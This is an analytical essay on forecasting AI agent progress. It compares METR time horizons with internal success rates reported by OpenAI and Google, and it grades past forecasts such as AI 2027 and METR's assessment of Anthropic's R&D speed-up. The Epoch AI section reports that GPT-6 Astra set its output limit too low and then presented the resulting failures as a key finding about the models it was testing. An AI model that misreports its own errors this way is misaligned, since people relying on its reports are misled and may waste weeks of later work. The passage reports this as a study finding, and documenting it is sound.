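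In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier line in January 2026 would have underestimated the rate of improvement within months.

Given steady growth in compute, the scaling-law formula would not have predicted the change either. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a roughly constant fraction, so the loss falls by less each year. But OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used much more compute, found a much better recipe or both. The formula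 may still hold with the right inputs, even though the trend over time broke.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a base model finished around March 2026. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported both OpenAI's long reliance on one base model and the repair of its pretraining problems, which supports this account. If this is right, the fast fall in OpenAI's loss should end when the backlog of research runs out. However, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is some evidence that catching up is not the full explanation.

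The change could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but reports that Toby Ord takes the possibility seriously and that OpenAI's test set is small. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's results partly ease this concern, because using code instead of ordinary web text made little difference for the open models.

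The capability indices showed no break in trend, which matters more for forecasting long tasks. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by roughly 13 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year should add about 25 points a year from pretraining alone. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI's score rose at a rate of 13.5 points a year, no faster than the existing trend. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own index. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so scores can rise without a lower loss, and a lower loss may raise them less than expected.

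The effect on agents may be delayed because developers need time to train a better base model to use tools and finish jobs. Pachocki thinks pretraining could see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. This evidence makes it reasonable to give more weight to faster doublings in 2027, but it doesn't justify dividing METR's doubling time by seven.

### Chip limits and deliberate delays

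Forecasting from inputs such as compute has a clear advantage over extrapolating a trend over time because the forecast can be adjusted when growth in the inputs changes. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, with a factor of four from hardware and a factor of three from better training methods, and the time horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. If a chip shortage cuts hardware growth to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold. Progress slows to log(6)/log(12), or 72% of its former pace, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 5.0.

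The slowdown would be larger if the search for better recipes also required chips for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without being held back by a lack of chips, which rules out the most pessimistic views. A limit could still appear later, and some methods may work only at a larger scale.

Deliberate delays are harder to model because they depend on decisions. Lifland and colleagues leave them out and forecast as if companies will go as fast as they technically can. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would continue. At half the pace,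 the next doubling of the horizon would take about seven months instead of 3.6. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to put more into reinforcement learning.

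## How measured task lengths compare with real work

METR tests agents on tasks that it chooses and prepares. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published records of what happened when their own staff gave agents ordinary work. The agents often failed at tasks far shorter than METR's time horizons would suggest.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI studies the coding-agent sessions of its research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The success rates exclude sessions with uncertain outcomes.

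OpenAI's second report, from November, compared March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these figures don't continue the series in the September chart. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents.

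Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. For example, if OpenAI excluded 30% of sessions and agents succeeded in 46% of the rest, the success rate over all sessions could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range if the unclear cases are mostly hard ones.

Agents did much worse at writing inference code (25%) than at monitoring training runs (79%). A computer can test much of the inference code, so a forecaster can't assume that agents will do well on every task a computer can check. Part of the difference could come from length, because the two sets of tasks weren't matched for it.

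Agents do much better when people help. In October, they finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. In the September report, more than half of successful tasks of that length needed an intervention. If that was still true in October, the success rate with help was over 70%. This is only a rough estimate because the periods and methods differ, but it helps explain why the median researcher in an OpenAI survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents.

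People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output between January and August, although every category of research work had grown. Agents were especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

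### Turning success rates into a horizon

METR's formula can convert OpenAI's two October figures into a rough time horizon. The geometric midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. The log odds of success are ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 in the shorter band and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 in the longer one. The difference gives a slope of β = 0.46 per doubling.

For a 50% success rate, the log-odds of success have to rise from −0.16 to zero. They rise by 0.46 each time the task length halves, so this takes 0.16/0.46, or 0.35 halvings, and the 50% horizon is 2.8 ÷ 2^0.35, or about 2.2 hours. For an 80% success rate, the log-odds have to reach 1.39, which takes another three halvings and gives a horizon of about 16 minutes.

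The 50% horizon is fairly stable because the 46% success rate is already close to 50%, but the 80% horizon is extrapolated to much shorter tasks. If the success rate in the longer band were 32%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and if it were 38%, the 80% horizon would be under 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.4 hours.

### Naam's comparison

In November the writer Ramez Naam argued that figures like these contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam used the relation between Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores and METR's results to infer horizons from the ECI, then compared them with the companies' internal horizons. At 80% success, the inferred horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's data came from the model card, or technical fact sheet, for Gemini 4 Argon.

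Naam also compared the internal figures with an inferred horizon for the best models on September 1. That horizon was 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the internal horizons:

- OpenAI: 26.7 × 60 ÷ 133 = 12 minutes
- Google: 26.7 × 60 ÷ 177 = 9 minutes

OpenAI's October success rates give an estimate of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. If the ratio of 33 is relative to the same 12 minutes, the inferred horizon for matching models is about 6.6 hours (33 × 12 minutes).

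One objection is that Naam inferred the benchmark horizons, which METR didn't measure. The figure of 26.7 hours looks much too high. METR found that the 50% horizon of a model released in April was 5.6 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, 26.7 hours at 80% success would correspond to about 150 hours at 50% success, but METR's November measurements put the best models at only about 40 hours.

The ECI also combines fields in which a model may not be equally strong. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If a doubling of the horizon corresponds to 3.8 points, the six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering corresponds to a threefold difference in horizon.

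Naam's ratio of 133 doesn't survive this objection, but the headline ratio of 33 hardly changes when METR's measurement replaces the inferred horizon. Dividing a 50% horizon of 40 hours by 5.6 gives an 80% horizon of 7.1 hours, or about 429 minutes. This is 26 times the 16 minutes estimated from OpenAI's data, or 36 times Naam's figure of 12 minutes.

Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that released data, but that can't explain the gap for OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra is among the models that METR put at about 40 hours.

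At 50% success, METR's figure of 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. This ratio is a better comparison than the one at 80% success because it needs much less extrapolation.

### How much of the gap comes from different definitions

Some tasks that people give to agents are impossible. The idea may not work, the agent may lack access to a system it needs, or the request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. METR repairs or removes faulty tasks, so its tests should contain few impossible tasks.

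If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have finished 46/80, or 57.5%, of the possible tasks in the shorter band and about 44% in the longer one. The 50% horizon on possible tasks would be 4.1 hours, and METR's figure would be 10 times as long instead of 18 times. The effect is larger at 80% success, because even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80% of all tasks, however short, and its recorded 80% horizon could be close to zero.

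Impossible tasks probably aren't the whole explanation. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the experiment in which an agent's code often passed the maintainers' tests, but none of the reviewed submissions was ready to merge. Staff had checked by hand that agents could solve every issue without private information. Those agents were much weaker than current ones, but the experiment shows that code can pass tests without being usable, even when every task is possible.

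Differences in how human time is estimated could explain even more of the gap. METR bases its horizons on newcomers' times, while OpenAI's estimates may assume more experience. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a related study of OpenAI's Codex tool, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues classified requests by how long "an experienced human" would need. If a newcomer would need five times as long as the person OpenAI has in mind, which is the smallest ratio METR found on its own software, OpenAI's 2.2-hour horizon is equivalent to 11 hours on METR's scale.

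The table combines these two possible corrections. Their values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the share of impossible tasks or the right conversion for OpenAI's work.

| Assumption about OpenAI's October tasks | 50% horizon | METR's 40 hours is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.2 hours | 18 |
| A fifth of tasks are impossible | 4.1 hours | 10 |
| A newcomer needs five times as long | 11 hours | 3.6 |
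| Both | 21 hours | 1.9 |

Random errors in the classifier's estimates could also make the 80% gap look worse. If the two-to-four-hour band contains some tasks that really take twenty hours, and the longer band contains some that take one, the success rates in the two bands will be closer together. This flattens the fitted curve and shortens the 80% horizon.

Interventions also add some uncertainty. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded alone, or change the request halfway through, neither of which happens in METR's tests.

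Other differences make OpenAI's agents look better than they would on a representative sample of the company's work. Researchers can do a task themselves when they expect an agent to fail, so the tasks they delegate are probably easier for agents than the rest of their work. They also rarely delegate planning.

Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean agents can take over a week of a researcher's work. But calling METR's chart wrong goes too far, because much of the gap between measured task lengths and real work could come from comparing newcomers' hours with experts' hours. A company could get both results from the same agent.

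### Growth

Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecasters projected, citing the change in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. As a check over a longer period, the table applies the same two-point calculation to OpenAI's March and October success rates, with and without the assumption that a fifth of tasks are impossible.

| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
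|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as recorded | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80%, as recorded | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, if a fifth of tasks are impossible | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 3.9 months |
| 80%, if a fifth of tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 5.9 months |

At 50% success, the horizon's doubling time is close to METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, the recorded horizon grows very slowly, which supports Naam. But a constant share of impossible tasks alone would produce most of that slowness. As agents improve, their success rate on short tasks approaches the ceiling set by the impossible tasks, while their success rate on longer tasks can still rise. The curve of success rate against task length therefore flattens, and the recorded 80% horizon barely moves.

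A forecaster can't tell from two bands which explanation is right. OpenAI could largely settle this by having people attempt a random sample of the failed tasks.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents could bias the growth rate in either direction. Suppose all the tasks in March were routine, and agents completed 23% of them. By October, agents completed 60% of routine tasks, but 35% of the tasks researchers assigned were harder ones of the same length, which agents completed only 20% of the time. The overall success rate in October would be 46%, so the published figures would understate the improvement on routine tasks. If researchers instead learned to avoid requests that agents usually fail, the figures would overstate it.

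There is good evidence that people are asking agents to do more. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's bands already control for task length, so this rise is not a direct reason to adjust the growth rate. But people who try longer tasks are probably trying harder short ones too.

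A controlled experiment avoids the problem by keeping the task fixed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

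On the ECI line, Fable 5's horizon is nearly four times that of Opus 4.6. The experiment was a pilot on a single task, but it suggests that a fourfold longer horizon may not make people four times as productive, because they still have to choose what to try and check the results.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's sessions, but Epoch AI has described a smaller trial in which experts judged the finished work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools. The grading rubric reflected the standards Epoch AI expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

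In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Hong and colleagues say staff would have had to reject or revise every output. The share of rubric items an agent meets can therefore be much higher than the share of jobs it completes acceptably. If a job has ten independent requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each, it has only a 1.3% chance of meeting all ten. To have a 50% chance of meeting all ten, it needs a 93% chance on each.

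The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models. In a long project, a mistake like this could misdirect weeks of later work. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

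Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the company now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of remaining weaknesses, but it hides progress. If Epoch AI removes each task once agents master it, agents will fail every task in every edition of the trial. A forecaster should count the removed tasks as successes.

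In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer versions of the October leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, even though those two had the highest ECI scores. The trial covers only one small organization's work, and the organization's own staff set the standard. It is still much closer to the strict question than most benchmarks are, because both depend on whether experts would accept the result from a colleague.

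Agents' success rate on freelance projects is similarly low but growing fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of paid jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as automated if people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index first came out. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better harnesses, which account for some of the improvement.

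### Work that depends on judgment

The weakest results come from tasks where even experts have no quick way to tell whether an answer is good. Newsroom America reports that models fell short on two such tasks in METR's November update, designing useful evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task need take weeks, so these failures don't depend on length. An agent that can't tell a promising direction from a poor one will have that problem throughout a project, and a longer horizon on software tasks wouldn't by itself fix it.

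*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a more precise measurement by testing whether a model can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers rated them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs on which the raters had strong opinions.

Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error on the model's score is about 5 percentage points, so the model was probably better than chance but clearly worse than people. Because the test keeps only pairs with strong preferences, the gap could differ for the closer calls researchers often face.

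Research can be hard even when the result is easy to measure. In July METR (2026) reported preliminary runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It measured their progress as an expenditure horizon, the amount of research spending that the agents' gains would match. The runs cost more than $10,000, and METR estimated the horizon at $0 to $3,000. The agents had clear feedback, because a computer can quickly time the training program, but improvements that other people have missed are hard to find.

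None of these tests measures how fast agents' judgment is improving. The score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% before its recent rise, so a low score doesn't mean that progress will be slow.

Better forecasts will require more tasks of this kind. The LessWrong proposal *benchmarking real work* suggests collecting them as a by-product of ordinary software jobs. An engineer saves the project and a rough specification before starting work. Afterwards, an AI turns the finished job into a detailed specification and grading criteria. The engineer can check the criteria or grade an agent's version with little effort because they still remember the work well. An organization could use this method to measure agents on the work it wants to delegate.

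### Choosing a discount

A forecaster should first specify the kind of task, then estimate how much shorter the horizon is for that work than on METR's tests. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the gap delays the forecast date by a fixed time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is 3.6 months if the real-world horizon is half as long as METR's, 12 months if it is one-tenth as long, and 15 months if it is one-eighteenth as long. OpenAI's data are compatible with any of these ratios for the technical work that its researchers delegate. If the real-world horizon also doubles more slowly, the forecaster should use that slower rate for the whole period until the horizon reaches the target length.

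The discount depends on whose working time defines a task's length. In the easy question, task length is the time a skilled newcomer would need, and the tasks are checkable, so METR's scale already fits it well. In the strict question, task length is the time needed by someone who knows the project. If OpenAI's estimates are also based on the time of someone who knows the project, a forecaster can start from OpenAI's internal horizons and shouldn't convert them into newcomers' hours.

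Going from OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes to 80 hours takes about 8.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 29 months from October 2026, or early 2029. If a fifth of the recorded tasks were impossible, the horizon starts at 44 minutes and reaches 80 hours in autumn 2028. With a doubling time of five months, these dates become early 2030 and summer 2029. METR's curve gave autumn 2027 for the same length and success rate. All four later dates depend on an uncertain 80% horizon and on the doubling time staying constant for seven or eight doublings.

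They also don't cover the half of the strict question's tasks that rely heavily on judgment. Work without quick feedback needs a separate discount, and nobody yet has the data to estimate one. A forecaster should give those tasks their own wide range of dates and narrow it only when agents' success on such work has risen far enough above zero to show a trend.

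## Past forecasts and how to combine the evidence

Several forecasts of agent progress are now old enough to compare with what happened. Such a forecast can be wrong about the slope (how fast agents improve) or the level (how capable they are at the start). It can also have the wrong target, as when someone correctly predicts scores on software tests but treats that prediction as a forecast about whole jobs.

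Level errors matter most, relative to errors in the doubling time, when the target is close. For an 80-hour target, the 2.3-fold level error that ErnestScribbler considered moves the forecast date more than changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven does. For a 2,000-hour target, the same level error still moves the date by only about four months, while the longer doubling time delays it by 19 months.

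### Forecasts of the time horizon

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's November update put the best models at about 40 hours, the top of that range. The starting level of about five hours was sound, so the error was mostly in the growth rate. The forecast implied 2.3 doublings in a year, but there were about three. The January forecasts did better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They predicted a score of 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166.

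Within weeks of that forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon. It solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, assuming anyone could measure a horizon that long.

The forecast of 100 hours in December now looks somewhat high. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 40 hours in mid-September becomes 78 hours by the end of December. The forecast growth rate was about right this time, since going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes a doubling every three and a half months. The starting value is more likely the problem. Alexander Barry's correction for errors in task times put Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 40 minutes instead of 12 hours. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the corrected value grows to 31 hours by mid-September, and 12 hours grows to 49. The measured 40 hours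 is between the two.

Ryan Greenblatt had revised his forecast in the opposite direction a few months earlier. At the start of 2025 he thought a very fast year was plausible, with an eight-hour horizon by the summer. GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 138 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but suspected that o3's release had brought a one-time jump. He therefore forecast a doubling about every 170 days, which would bring a two-week horizon around the start of 2028.

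This forecast was directly about multi-week tasks, and the date it predicted was probably about a year too late. The table splits the error into level and slope over the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, one of the models whose time horizon METR estimated at about 40 hours.

| Horizon of GPT-5 in August 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 138 minutes, METR's figure at the time | 170 days | 11.5 hours |
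| 214 minutes, after METR revised its tasks | 170 days | 17.8 hours |
| 214 minutes | 113 days | 40 hours |

Measured in doublings, about a third of the error came from the level and the rest from the slope. Greenblatt could not have foreseen METR's revision.

He also gave a 25% chance that agents would reach 80% success on one-month tasks by the start of 2028. At the time, that required their 80% time horizon to double every 96 days. If the best models now have an 80% horizon of about seven hours, it requires a doubling every 104 days. METR's November pace was a doubling about every 110 days, so the chance now looks much closer to even, at least for tasks like METR's.

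Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 25% to 15% in August 2025, then raised it to just under 30% in April 2026. Cotra's year-end guess more than quadrupled in seven weeks. The results of one or two models had a large effect on both forecasts. Estimates of a single model's time horizon are so imprecise that a forecaster who revises the trend's slope after every release will often be reacting to noise.

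### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario of AI progress up to superintelligence at the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's many numerical predictions with events and gave each one a pace. A pace of 0.65 means that ten months of real progress covered what the scenario had covered in six and a half months.

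Overall they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. That figure groups predictions by category, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come in December 2027 at a pace of 65% and in March 2027 at 90%.

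The individual errors had different causes:

- The slope was wrong for SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
- The level was wrong for AI's effect on research speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By their new estimates, AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had assumed it did at the start of the scenario.
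- For time horizons, the mistake was in a chart. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

Naam criticizes the scenario's target. At 80% success, its horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing newcomers' hours with experts' hours. But a curve that closely follows METR's tests can still be a bad forecast of what agents finish inside a company.

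Some forecast targets are too vague to score. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt had to turn this into a checkable claim before he could explain why he doubted it in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

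The biggest surprise relative to the AI Futures Model came in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The model's August forecasts for the Automated Coder were already wide. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030, while Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with a range extending to 2070.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks on the estimate. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training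 compute, staff numbers and AI use.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

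*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this protected information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. But it warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question either.

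In an earlier report, redaction concealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speedup. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

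Including internal models also changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He says the internal models rule this out, and that adding the newest ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

#### What the surprise says about the model

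Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches a simple calculation, since 80% of one doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

The surprise is smaller if METR's central estimate is too high. The same calculation converts METR's 1.3 to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.23, and the 1.4 for all developers to 1.31. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. So the low end of METR's range is close to at least one outside forecaster's prediction.

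If METR is right, the model may be wrong mainly about the level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so AI would have to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten.

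Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, but Kokotajlo's August estimate for software engineers was twofold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates that doubling overall progress takes a fivefold speed-up, and that the AI Futures Model would require a speed-up of about eightfold. All these figures depend on assumptions about how labor and computing power combine. In METR's experiment on a fixed research task, a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast as an older one did. Four successive gains of that size would make a tenfold speed-up.

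Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those futures, the median arrival date was February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo's median had been about the end of 2028, and all the authors now expect this AI during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

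Filtering uses the new evidence, but it makes the forecast depend on the model's least typical settings. If the model failed because of its structure, the futures that remain after filtering have the same flaw. The simpler methods aren't fully independent checks, since several extend Anthropic's staff surveys or automation data.

The assessment is a good reason to give more weight to faster doublings in 2027, when models that are now internal become public, but not to halve the doubling time when forecasting multi-week tasks. Public time horizons show no acceleration like Anthropic's. METR's November pace already includes AI-assisted progress from 2026, so speeding it up by METR's factor would count that progress twice.

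### When a demonstration changes a trend model

Demonstrations can affect a trend model's assumptions as well as its data. The April forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had previously thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

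He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models, including Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. A simple exponential gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. An 80% horizon of two hours must double 11.6 times to reach three working years. The shorter doubling time brings that date forward by 17 months, and the lower requirement by another six.

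Forecasters have good reason to change the requirement. They have to guess what horizon would let agents replace a software team, because nobody can measure it, and watching agents do real work is one of the few ways to improve the guess. If a model with a 12-hour horizon proves as useful as they expected a 36-hour model to be, the horizon needed for full automation is probably also shorter than they guessed. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite the rapid spread of coding agents. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

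Cotra gives another reason to think that a requirement of several years is too high. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among people, but most software projects of many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might then be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others and keeping detailed records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding more of it than the records contain. But if it works even for many projects, agents don't need to handle tasks of several years.

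One objection to this step is that it may count Opus 4.6 twice, because the model's measured horizon had already made the forecast date earlier. If Opus 4.6 was impressive only because of its 12-hour horizon, the impression adds no evidence beyond the measurement. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, as tripling the present horizon would. Kokotajlo could have reached the same date by keeping the three-year requirement and assuming that Opus 4.6 had a 36-hour horizon, which was well within METR's interval.

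If the horizon was underestimated, later measurements will be higher and correct the error, but a requirement that is too low may go unnoticed until the forecast date passes. Most published runs are successes, so impressions based on them will tend to be too favorable.

Kokotajlo was reasonable to lower the requirement, but the evidence did not justify choosing a factor of three over 1.5 or 5. The change would have been easier to defend if he had written down beforehand what he expected a model with a 12-hour horizon to do. He could then have lowered the requirement only for work that exceeded those expectations, and by an amount others could check.

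### A procedure

The following steps use each kind of evidence for what it measures best.

1. Fix the target first, including the kind of task, the success rate and whose working time counts. Changing these later can move the date by more than any new evidence does.

2. Take the slope from measured trends, because a single run has no rate of change. Give weights to several doubling times instead of choosing one. Wait for several models, or a long period, before changing the weights much.

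3. Take the level from the latest measurements on the most similar tasks, with a margin for errors in human times. Then use demonstrations to test it. If agents finish work that should be far beyond their horizon, the level may be too low for that kind of task, or success may fall more slowly with length than the curve assumes.

4. Count the attempts behind each demonstration. If the developer doesn't give the number, do the calculation for one attempt and for fifty. If the two results lead to different forecasts, the demonstration is too poorly documented to settle the matter.

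5. List the models and data behind each argument, and use each only once. Opus 4.6 appears in METR's trend, in Nicholas Carlini's compiler project and in the revised forecasts of Cotra, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. These are five arguments, but much of their evidence comes from one model.

6. Publish a distribution, with at least a median and the dates that have a 10% and a 90% chance of being late enough. Say in advance which results would change it, and by how much.

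The fifth step is the hardest because experts read each other's work. When three forecasters move their dates forward in the same month, they may all have seen the same chart. A forecaster can use another person's revision to find the evidence behind it, then evaluate that evidence directly.

### A worked example

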